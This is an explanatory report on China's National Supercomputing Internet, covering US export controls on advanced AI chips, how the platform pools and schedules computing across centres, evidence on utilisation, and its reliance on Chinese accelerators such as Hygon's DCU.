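# China's National Supercomputing Internet and US export controls on advanced chips

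## What the United States restricts and what China has built

The National Supercomputing Internet is a state-backed Chinese platform that connects computing centres under different owners and sells their capacity, along with software and AI models, through one online marketplace. China's Ministry of Science and Technology launched the project on 17 April 2023, six months after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The platform is operated by Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker that has been under US trade restrictions since 2019. Many people see the platform as China's response to the US controls, and judging that claim requires knowing what the controls forbid, whom they apply to, and when they took effect.

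### Accelerators

An accelerator is a chip, mounted on a board or "card", that does many simple calculations at once. A computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, has at most a few hundred cores, each good at working through varied instructions in order. An accelerator devotes most of its area to thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers. The most common accelerator is the GPU, originally designed for drawing graphics. Accelerators suit both training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and simulating the weather, which means updating millions of cells of air with the same equations.

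One card is far from enough for either job at full scale. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A good accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 500 years, and ten thousand of them would take about 18 days if they shared the work perfectly. A model of that size also does not fit in one card's memory during training, so the cards have to hold pieces of it and constantly exchange results. This makes the speed of the links between them almost as important as the speed of the chips.

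FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second. A figure in FLOPS means little without the number format, or precision, because the same chip runs far faster on short numbers than on long ones. Physical simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, while AI can use 16 bits or fewer. Chinese platforms meter and sell AI capacity in card-hours, where one card-hour is one accelerator used for one hour.

### Controls on the buyer

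US export controls require a licence, which may be refused, to send listed chips, equipment and software abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Some controls apply to particular buyers, whatever they want to buy, mainly through the Entity List, a register of organisations that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence.

Sugon has been on the Entity List since 24 June 2019. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations a second, and noted that the company had publicly acknowledged military users of its products. The same notice added three companies in the Hygon group. Sugon was the majority owner of one of them, a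 holding company called Higon, which had stakes in the other two. These were chip firms in Chengdu, one of which traded as Hygon and designed server processors. BIS based its case against the three companies on Sugon's ownership and did not accuse them of military work of their own. For every company it added, BIS required a licence for all items under US export jurisdiction and adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them.

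The United States added seven more supercomputing bodies to its Entity List on 8 April 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), they had bought US goods for activities in support of China's military, its military modernisation or its weapons programmes. Four were national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. The other three were chip designers: Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and a design centre in Shanghai. China later put the National Supercomputing Internet's core node, its main site, in Zhengzhou.

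Two years before the platform existed, its future operator, the chip company closest to that operator and several of the country's big public supercomputing centres had already lost normal access to US technology. The 2022 restrictions therefore affected the rest of China's computing industry much more than they affected Sugon, which had little access left.

The list has kept growing. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) counts 42 Chinese additions in March 2025 and another 23 that September. It also describes a weakness in the list, which covers only the named parts of a company and so lets unlisted firms keep buying. BIS wrote a rule extending the controls to affiliates of listed companies, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused it until 9 November 2026, unless BIS extends the pause.

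### Controls on the chip

On 7 October 2022 the United States extended its export restrictions from particular buyers to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence for China if it met a threshold for arithmetic speed and, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), could transfer data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS would normally refuse the licence.

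The rule also covered supercomputers as an end use. An exporter who knows that a product will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence, even if the product is otherwise ordinary. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet or less (quoted in DLA Piper, 2022). A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the volume is about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly a hall 20 metres square and three metres high. Under this definition, smaller centres spread across several cities do not count as one supercomputer, however good the network between them.

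Requiring a chip to pass both tests left an obvious way out. Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, produced a version of its A100 for China, the A800, with the same arithmetic and slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, closed this gap by dropping the link speed and using two other measures:

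- Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Multiplying by the bits stops a chip from gaining or losing points merely because it works with shorter numbers.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into something powerful.

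A data-centre chip falls into the upper tier if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Licence applications to export these chips to China faced a presumption of denial. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The 2023 rule let exporters of lower-tier chips notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the lower tier's 2,400 threshold.

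The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies that had asked for more time to prepare in 2022 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever they operate. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that BIS had to restate that point in guidance of 31 May 2026 because exporters had become unsure which rules it still enforced.

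The uncertainty was understandable because US policy had both tightened and loosened in 2025. The Congressional Research Service records that the Trump administration first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August, approved its sale on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. In May, BIS had also concluded that Huawei developed its Ascend accelerators in violation of US controls, and warned that using them would itself be a violation. It relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

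### The H200, and computing abroad

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls through the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which provides for case-by-case review of applications to export chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule's example is Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of nearly 16,000, more than three times the 2023 limit. Exports are subject to strict conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, the exports must not delay orders from American buyers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

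Two further conditions affect platforms like the National Supercomputing Internet. The applicant must certify that no end-user control prohibits the sale, so the change does not help buyers on the Entity List. The buyer must also screen its remote customers to keep listed organisations off the machines. A private Chinese cloud company could therefore hope for H200s after January 2026, but Sugon and the Zhengzhou centre still faced a presumption of denial.

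A Chinese company can also rent American chips located in another country. In November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule targeting this practice; such a rule takes effect before the public has commented. The BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), gives 16 November as the filing date and 19 November as the effective date.

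The rule requires exporters to get a licence to ship covered chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, which is a small cluster by current standards. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance their workloads. BIS therefore now counts machines in different buildings together, which it did not do under its 2022 definition of a supercomputer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Separately, exporters now need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered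 buyers.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that Beijing calls the controls "economic coercion" and that commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or viewer sees next, may qualify for an exemption. The rule changes little for machines inside China, since advanced chips already needed a licence to get there. It mainly affects Chinese companies that had been renting computing capacity abroad, and if it works, some of them will have to look for capacity at home.

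On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping its licensed Hopper data-centre products, which include the H200, to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts sales of those products to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia forecasts none for the next quarter. The halt was the company's decision rather than a new ban, and Kress did not explain it or indicate whether it was permanent.

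### The platform

The science ministry and a consortium started the project. The consortium reportedly grew from 22 founding members to 82 by January 2024. Sugon operates the platform, according to *国家スパコンインターネット、1日平均ジョブ数が30万件突破* (2026), an article in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, the Communist Party newspaper's website. The article describes the platform as a forerunner of a single national computing network. The platform opened to users in April 2024, and People's Daily Online reported its formal release on April 12.

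To customers, the National Supercomputing Internet looks much like a commercial cloud service. The fullest description comes from Caixun's *国家最大算力网络接入十万卡超智融合算力池* (2026), a promotional article that marked the opening of the Zhengzhou core node on 9 July 2026. Users can buy accelerator time by the card-hour and storage by volume. They can also send requests to a ready-made AI model and pay by the token. An application store offers products including a satellite map service, a cybersecurity platform and the AI application ChatExcel. A separate community section holds models, prepared software environments and AI agents that a user can start with one click.

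In July the platform offered each new user a package that it valued at 1,000 yuan: 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens and 500 gigabytes of storage. This implies a price below 5 yuan per card-hour, since the 1,000 yuan also covers the tokens and storage. Two hundred card-hours are enough to run eight cards for about a day, which is sufficient to test a method or adapt a small model but not to train a large one. Users could earn 20 more card-hours for each friend they referred, up to 1,000. Caixun describes the target customers as university groups, young researchers, AI developers and small companies, for whom getting supercomputer time used to involve complicated applications and specialist help.

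The figures for the platform's size in 2026 come from its operator and from state or promotional media:

| Measure | Figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | over 3.5 million | Cao Zhennan, a vice-president of Sugon, in People's Daily Online (September); also Caixun (July) |
| Accelerator cards | over 250,000 | Cao Zhennan, in People's Daily Online (September); also Caixun (July) |
| Registered users | over 1.7 million | People's Daily Online (September) |
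| Jobs per day | over 300,000 on average, over 1 million at peak | People's Daily Online (September) |
| Sellers in the application store | over 880 | People's Daily Online (September) |
| Orders placed | over 240,000 | People's Daily Online (September) |

The hardware totals are the same in July and September, so they are probably rounded milestones rather than running counts. They also cover machines connected to the platform, which it may not own or be able to assign freely. Neither outlet breaks the 250,000 cards down by model or gives their speed at any numerical precision. The total therefore can't be converted into FLOPS or compared with an American cluster, because a current top accelerator can do many times the work of one from five years ago.

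In January 2026, People's Daily Online reported that the platform had one million users. Registrations rose by some 70% over the next eight months or so, while the platform was offering free computing to anyone who signed up. The daily average of 300,000 jobs is roughly one job for every six registered users. The job count does not distinguish between a test that runs for seconds and a simulation that occupies hundreds of cards for a week.

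## How pooling works and what idle capacity can add

Pooling, the idea behind the National Supercomputing Internet, means registering, measuring and scheduling many centres' machines as if they were one stock. The platform's consortium set out the design in a white paper, *超算互联网白皮书* (2024). A pooled centre must keep each customer's work separate, measure what each customer uses, and let a scheduler allocate its machines, down to a single accelerator card if necessary.

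Pooling leaves the machines where they are. A large cluster puts thousands of accelerator cards in one place and joins them with fast links, which the consortium put at 200 to 400 gigabits a second between servers in 2024. Two pooled centres with 5,000 cards each can complete as many small jobs as one cluster of 10,000 similar cards, but they can't run a job that needs 10,000 closely linked cards. The platform's core node in Zhengzhou is a large cluster, although Caixun's article on its opening calls it a "pool".

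Customers of an ordinary cloud also share machines, but one company usually controls all the machines and can choose the chips and set the prices. The National Supercomputing Internet has to work with many owners, who have bought different chips, run different scheduling software and have their own local customers.

Chinese research centres had been sharing machines for years before the platform existed. According to the consortium, the academic network CNGrid opened in December 2005 with eight sites, and by 2022 it had 22 sites and more than 7,000 research teams using it. In 2020 Sugon launched a service that scheduled work across more than ten centres. The consortium wanted to extend this kind of sharing from academic research to industry, and to add a marketplace where the machines' owners get paid.

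### Other Chinese computing networks

China has several projects for linking computing centres, and their figures are easy to confuse. In *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank affiliated to the industry ministry, lists the National Supercomputing Internet alongside telecom operators' networks, local platforms and China Computing NET.

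China Computing NET, a Pengcheng Laboratory project, launched its first phase in June 2022. The consortium says the network manages more than 20 centres with over 3,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision. According to *国家超算互联网获2026年“数据要素×”大赛全国总决赛一等奖* (赵, 2026), the National Supercomputing Internet had more than 30 centres in 14 provinces in October 2026. The consortium hoped to connect the two networks.

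The industry ministry has its own system of interconnection nodes, which works more like a public register. Under the ministry's plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a centre signs up with a regional node, receives a unique identifier for its capacity and files it with the national node. Resellers can then find the capacity and sell it. Local companies or public institutions run the regional nodes, while the communications authorities control the identifiers and monitor the market. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports 17 approved regional nodes. These nodes exchange information and assign work, so their number doesn't indicate how many accelerators are available through them.

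Reuters (2025) reported that the ministry was also working with China's three state telecom companies on a national cloud service to sell surplus capacity. A CAICT engineer's presentation gave 2028 as the target for standardised connections between public computing centres nationwide.

The planned "national integrated computing network" sits above all these projects. In September 2026 People's Daily reported in *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* that a trial platform for this network monitored over 60% of the country's computing capacity and had more than 20 scheduling organisations as members. The National Supercomputing Internet joined on 28 August, according to TMTPost (2026). Monitoring a machine is much easier than sending work to it, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that China has pooled most of its capacity. The 2,185 exaflops that China Daily reports for June 2026 is the AI computing capacity of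 the whole country, not the amount the platform controls.

### Following one job

Suppose a car maker wants to simulate the airflow around 200 versions of a wing mirror, each as a separate job. The white paper describes what would be needed to run these jobs at whichever centres have spare capacity.

The centres must first join the platform. The consortium allows exclusive access, access by proxy and access through an API, a standard interface between programs. If these terms have their usual meanings, a centre with exclusive access hands a block of machines over to the platform, a centre with a proxy receives jobs through an intermediary program, and a centre with an API keeps its own system and answers requests for capacity. Owners should be easier to persuade to join if they keep more control, but the platform can then promise its customers less.

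The platform then registers the machines and tracks their load and availability. It meters processors in core-hours and accelerators in card-hours, but different chips do different amounts of computation in an hour. The consortium therefore listed as an unsolved problem how to measure different resources in a common way, with live information about their state.

When the car maker submits its 200 jobs, the scheduler has to work out what they need and match them to centres. It considers each centre's hardware, software environment, price and workload, and must also respect the priorities of different users. Ideally the customer never needs to know where a job runs. The consortium called scheduling one of the platform's major challenges, since a mistake about any of these conditions could leave a job waiting in a queue or failing when it starts.

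The software and the data also have to reach the chosen centre. The platform can package a program with the software it depends on, but a program built for one type of chip may not run on another. The consortium wanted developers to prepare a program once and run it anywhere, but listed this among the unsolved problems.

Moving data was another open problem. Users had usually sent large datasets by courier on hard drives. China Mobile and the supercomputing centre in Wuxi tested a network alternative that moved 4 terabytes in three hours, an average of about 3 gigabits a second. That is fast enough for a simulation that runs for a day, but a petabyte, 250 times as much data, would take a month at that speed.

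Finally, the platform bills the car maker and pays the centres. The white paper provided for fixed and tiered prices but said the industry still had to work out how to settle accounts and share revenue across regions. It also listed faster networks and security among the main technical problems. An attacker who gets into one centre may be able to reach others, and every centre has to trust users admitted by another organisation.

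In 2024, the consortium had not yet found a complete solution for any stage of this process. The platform also had no national or industry standards yet, so even joining it could require custom work.

### What works in 2026

In February 2025 the industry ministry (MIIT) still treated scheduling across centres as a research task. Its *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) invited companies and institutes to build a system that could manage at least five centres with different hardware, with pilots in at least two industries by 2026. In January 2026 CAICT wrote that users working across regions, owners and chip types still struggled to find capacity, move it to where they needed it and use it well. In April it again named mixed hardware, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply to demand as constraints in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026).

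In October 赵 reported that the platform was using pooling and scheduling across clusters in different regions. It had just won first prize in the data infrastructure section of a national competition, partly for this technology. The prize is weak evidence of how well the technology works, because the National Data Administration helped organise the competition and also runs the trial platform that the National Supercomputing Internet joined in August.

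The number of jobs is better evidence. 每经网's *国家超算互联网用户突破170万* (2026) gives a total of more than 270 million jobs by 12 September, or about 307,000 a day over the roughly 880 days since the platform opened. Sugon's reported daily average of over 300,000 is close to this, so it may cover the platform's whole life rather than its recent activity.

A system that handles this many jobs can accept work, run it and keep accounts at scale. But the total counts a job the same way whether the scheduler sent it to another city or the user had already chosen a centre. A website that sold time at separate centres could reach the same total with only a shared login and bill.

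In July 2026 Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, said that optimising across centres and smoothing out peaks had raised the network's utilisation from under 50% to full load. If true, this would be the platform's most important result. Cao didn't say how Sugon measured it or over what period. Large systems rarely stay at full load for long, because they need time for repairs and for assembling enough free cards to start big jobs. When the platform joined the trial in August, TMTPost listed building a scheduling platform and writing technical standards among its tasks, which suggests the work was far from finished.

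### Idle machines in a shortage

Utilisation is the share of available computing time spent on users' work. The estimates for China in 2024 and 2025 were all low, but measured different things. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a government research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their CPU capacity, which tells us little about accelerators in public centres. In March 2025 the journalist Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. This is an upper limit, and according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), it came from Chinese news outlets.

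The best estimate of utilisation is probably the 20–30% that four unnamed sources gave Reuters in July 2025. It comes from insiders, not a survey, but Reuters also found evidence of overbuilding in procurement documents. State investment in data centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. More than 100 projects had been cancelled in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments expected the state to buy the capacity and often built without checking whether anyone needed it.

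A year later, companies were complaining of a shortage. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the financial newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) that the company had never had quite enough computing infrastructure. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3% in 2025, less than planned, mainly because it couldn't buy enough GPUs. In July 2026 an executive at the chip maker Moore Threads said that demand exceeded supply (杨, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场*). Zhou Zhifeng of the investment firm Qiming told the same newspaper that servers once priced at 3 million yuan were selling for more than 10 million. Moore Threads sells accelerators and Qiming invests in the industry, so both benefit from talk of a shortage. Tencent's unspent budget is more convincing evidence because Tencent is a buyer.

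Timing explains some of the contradiction. The low utilisation figures predate the surge in demand from AI agents, and some of the idle machines are probably in use now. But machines can also stay idle during a shortage because they don't suit the customers who need computing power. A company that needs 2,000 linked cards can't use twenty centres with 100 spare cards each. Reuters found that many centres had a mixture of Nvidia chips and Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend, which are hard to combine in one service. Some customers would have to rewrite their software before they could use the available chips.

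Location also matters because Chinese planners encouraged companies to build in the west, where energy is cheaper, while most demand is in the east. Reuters reported that many western centres had missed a government target of 20 milliseconds for network delay. TechSpot describes a new centre in Zhengzhou that gave local technology firms free computing vouchers and still struggled to find users. A national marketplace can help if the main problem is that customers don't know about the capacity or find it hard to buy, but it can't do much for a centre with the wrong chips.

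Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory, compares a computing network to an electricity grid, which lets a power station sell its surplus to places that need it. Pooling has the same appeal, but computing capacity is less interchangeable than electricity, because a customer whose program runs only on certain chips may be unable to use a centre that has different ones.

Suppose several centres have 100,000 identical accelerators between them and use them 30% of the time. They do as much work as 30,000 accelerators running constantly. If pooling raises utilisation to 60%, they do as much as 60,000. The centres gain the work of 30,000 fully used accelerators, or 720,000 accelerator-hours a day, without buying more chips.

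These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on the platform. They also assume there are suitable customers for every extra hour. If half the extra hours are on cards that customers can't use, the gain falls to 15,000 cards. In a general shortage, the most convenient machines are likely to be full already, and the platform has to find work for the rest. I therefore expect the gain in 2026 to be smaller than the 2025 utilisation figures suggest.

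### Work that distance allows

Sending a job to another city takes time, and how much this matters depends on how often the machines need to exchange data. In November 2023 the telecom company CITIC Networks tested a 100-gigabit link between Beijing and Guangzhou, using a method that writes data directly into a distant computer's memory. The consortium reports that equipment designed to tolerate lost data reached 85 gigabits a second, while ordinary equipment reached 29 gigabits a second.

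For example, a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending it over the link at 85 gigabits a second takes about 13 seconds.

This delay hardly matters for inference, which means answering users' requests with a finished model. A centre can copy the model's weights once and use them for months, and the requests and answers are tiny by comparison. 环球网 reports that the delay between China's eight national computing hubs is now largely within 20 milliseconds, which few chatbot users would notice. Zhou told 杨 that demand for inference overtook demand for training in 2026, so demand is growing fastest for the work that suits pooling.

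Training is much harder to spread out. In a common method, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights, which take up about as much space as the weights themselves. The earlier example was a 70-billion-parameter model that trains for 18 days on 10,000 accelerators. If each step covers 10 million tokens, that run has 1.5 million steps of about one second each. With half of the accelerators in Beijing and half in Guangzhou, a 13-second exchange after every step would stretch the run to about eight months, and the accelerators would spend more than nine-tenths of that time waiting.

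The car maker's simulations of 200 mirrors suit pooling because none needs results from another. A single huge simulation doesn't, because its neighbouring parts have to exchange results at every step. The platform's largest simulations ran inside the core node, according to 赵's *“大国重器”从专业工具走向“人人可用”* (2026). One of them used 90,000 cards to model 3.16 trillion atoms.

Obstacles remain even at a single site. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told 中国证券报 in July 2026 that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. Leading Chinese developers had completed training runs on the Zhengzhou system using about 10,000 cards.

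Researchers have eased the limit on training across distant sites by having the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, the 13 seconds in the example would add less than 3% to the training time. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents.

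This helps a few large centres more than many small ones, because every site still needs enough closely linked accelerators to train a full copy of the model. Fast sites may also have to wait for slow ones, and combining changes less often can affect how well the model learns. The industry ministry's 2025 campaign included research on networks for distributed AI centres, which it described as a growing trend.

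Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang sells computing capacity, told 中国证券报 that fast private networks already let model developers use capacity from two providers together. He said annual line rental, which could once reach a million yuan or more, had fallen to between 200,000 and 300,000 yuan. But Fang thinks customers should build the systems that divide up the work, since they care most about the cost. On this view, a national platform should provide the connections and leave much of the scheduling to its users.

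*Dawn of the supercomputing internet*, from the newsletter theasymmetric, quotes the state-owned investment group CITIC as arguing that China couldn't concentrate computing power as the United States does and would have to strengthen it through networks. Sugon has since both concentrated computing power and networked it. The company opened a 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou, and Li said it had begun work on a second with a research institute in Beijing.

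## How far the platform runs on Chinese chips

In April 2026 the National Supercomputing Internet doubled the size of its main cluster. Chik, in *China doubles 'AI for science' computing scale in 2 months*, cites the state broadcaster CCTV as saying that all the new accelerators were domestically made. "Domestic" can mean at least four things here:

- Chinese engineers designed the chip.
- Factories in China made and packaged it.
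- Its memory, and the design tools and licensed designs behind it, are Chinese too.
- Its software needs no foreign system, above all CUDA, the Nvidia programming system for which most AI software was first written.

The accelerators at the core node in Zhengzhou are almost certainly a Chinese design, but whether they meet the other three standards is much less clear. Most of the platform's cards are at other sites.

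### The cards in Zhengzhou and elsewhere

The core node began trial operation in February 2026 with three clusters of about 10,000 cards each. By April it had 60,000 cards, according to Sugon's reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange about a planned bond issue (2026). Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026) reports that it had more than 100,000 when it formally opened in July.

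CCTV credited the cards to Sugon, but Sugon mainly builds computers, and the chips probably come from Hygon. Both companies are on the US Entity List. Hygon calls its accelerator the DCU (Deep-learning Computing Unit). *超节点系列报告二*, a Chinese brokerage report by 陈海进 and 李雅文 (2026), describes DCUs as the computing core of Sugon's large AI systems.

The rest of the platform is harder to describe. Ma (2026), in *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*, gives a total for the whole platform in April, which can be set beside the July total:

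| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards in Zhengzhou | 60,000 | over 100,000 |
| Cards on the whole platform | over 200,000 | over 250,000 |
| Difference: cards elsewhere | about 140,000 | about 150,000 |

These rounded figures suggest that Zhengzhou supplied about four-fifths of the growth between April and July and now holds about 40% of the cards. The published totals don't break down the other 60% by maker, so Ascend's and Nvidia's shares are unknown. Reuters found in 2025 that many Chinese centres had a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips, and some of these centres are probably members of the platform. The claim about domestic accelerators therefore can't be extended from one cluster to the whole platform.

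### How fast a card is

Sugon builds its clusters from supernodes, groups of accelerators wired together so tightly that they work as one machine. Its scaleX640 supernode fits 640 cards into a single cabinet. Sixteen cabinets make a cluster of 10,240 cards with a total speed of over 5 exaFLOPS, or 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to 李 (2025), in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*. Dividing the total by the number of cards gives:

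5 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10,240 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁴, or about 490 teraFLOPS a card.

In its reply to the exchange, Sugon repeats the total without giving the number format, which greatly affects the figure. The figure can't be for the 64-bit numbers that many simulations need, because even Nvidia's H100 reaches only 60 teraFLOPS at that precision. It is probably for 16-bit numbers, the usual basis for rating AI capacity in China, but could be for 8-bit.

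Nvidia rates the H100, introduced in 2022, at 2,000 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, but the chip does about 1,000 without a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. If Sugon's figure is for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, its card is about half as fast as an H100 and, by Nvidia's ratings, about 1.6 times as fast as the older A100. Nvidia's newer B200 would then be more than four times as fast as Sugon's card, at roughly 2,250 teraFLOPS. If Sugon's figure is for 8-bit numbers, its card is a quarter as fast as an H100.

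Under the US export controls' measure of total processing performance, the Sugon card would score about 490 × 16 = 7,840 at 16 bits, half the H200's score but more than three times the H20's. On arithmetic speed alone, a Chinese customer would have had little reason to prefer an H20. Memory and software also matter, and Nvidia has a strong advantage in software.

Cards outside Zhengzhou may be much slower. In its reply to the exchange, Sugon says it has built and operated over 30 exaFLOPS of AI capacity in more than 30 cities. At 490 teraFLOPS each, the 60,000 cards in Zhengzhou in April would account for 29 exaFLOPS of that. Either the national total is out of date or uses a different number format, or Sugon's older machines add very little.

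When Sugon launched scaleX in December 2025, its senior vice-president Li Bin said that some of its technology had already passed the NVL576, a system Nvidia plans for 2027. A scaleX cabinet holds more than 576 accelerators, but each is probably slower than an Nvidia chip from 2022. The network supports Li's claim better. Sugon's scaleFabric moves 400 gigabits a second with a delay of under a microsecond at each end, and Sugon says it developed the switch chips and network cards itself. scaleFabric is meant to replace InfiniBand, a foreign technology that 环球网 reports is used in about 60% of the world's high-performance systems.

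### Hygon's DCU and Huawei's Ascend

The DCU is a general-purpose GPU, so it can run almost any calculation that splits into many similar parts, at precisions from 64 bits down to the short formats used in AI. This suits a platform that sells computing for both physical simulation and AI.

It also makes programming the DCU similar to programming an Nvidia chip. A CUDA program sends the accelerator small functions called kernels. The chip runs thousands of copies of a kernel at once, each on different data, and groups them into blocks within which the copies can share fast memory. The DCU supports HIP, a programming interface from the American chip company AMD that uses the same arrangement. Many HIP commands differ from their CUDA equivalents only in name, so a translation program can often convert the code. The programmer then has to recompile it, because a program compiled for an Nvidia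 chip won't run on a DCU.

Hygon supplies the compiler, mathematical libraries and debugging tools in a package called the DCU Toolkit (DTK). Its annual report, *2025 年年度报告*, describes the result as a "CUDA-like" environment. The DCU can therefore run without Nvidia software, but its own software follows an American design. AMD has published the code for HIP, so the United States would find it hard to cut off access. Hygon still has to keep up as Nvidia adds features to CUDA and developers start using them.

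Huawei's Ascend accelerators are built mainly for neural networks, around units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and they use Huawei's own software, CANN. Developers whose models rely on a standard framework such as PyTorch can use an adapter, but those who have written special CUDA kernels usually have to rewrite them. Ascend is also less suited to simulations that need 64-bit arithmetic.

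Huawei's Ascend chip and Sugon's card may be close in speed. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) reports that the Atlas 950 supernode Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 Ascend chips and a claimed speed of 1 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, or about 980 teraFLOPS a chip. Accelerators commonly run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, which would put an Ascend chip near 490 teraFLOPS, the same as Sugon's card if Sugon's figure is for 16 bits.

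Hygon's chips are also reaching customers outside the platform. TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026) reports that UCloud, a commercial cloud company, began offering the chips in August.

### What runs on the DCU

Sugon told the stock exchange that its software covers more than 99% of CUDA operators, the basic calculations that make up AI programs, and that it had adapted more than 400 major models. It said developers could move existing applications without noticing the change.

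About a month later, the computing centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave a much less optimistic account. "The supporting software ecosystem still lags," it said in a statement quoted in Global Times' *China launches 'yisuan computing ark' full-stack platform* (2026), adding that many scientific and industrial programs were hard to run efficiently on domestic systems. The centre was introducing Yisuanfangzhou, a software platform that Sugon had helped develop, to address the problem.

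Yisuanfangzhou includes an AI tool that translates CUDA code to run on Chinese chips. Wang Yangang, who led the project, said in China Daily's *China unveils software platform to boost use of homegrown supercomputing chips* (2026) that the tool could do in 30 minutes what took an engineer about 10 hours. Its developers report an automatic success rate of 71%, more than 20 percentage points above the main Chinese alternatives. They plan to connect Yisuanfangzhou to the National Supercomputing Internet.

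Sugon's 99% and the academy's 71% measure different things. Popular AI models mostly use a few hundred standard operators, which a chipmaker can support one by one. Scientific programs often contain kernels that researchers wrote themselves over many years. An operator counts towards the 99% even if it runs slowly, and a single missing operator can stop a program from working. Sugon's figure is therefore a more useful guide for a customer who wants to run a well-known language model than for one with an old simulation code.

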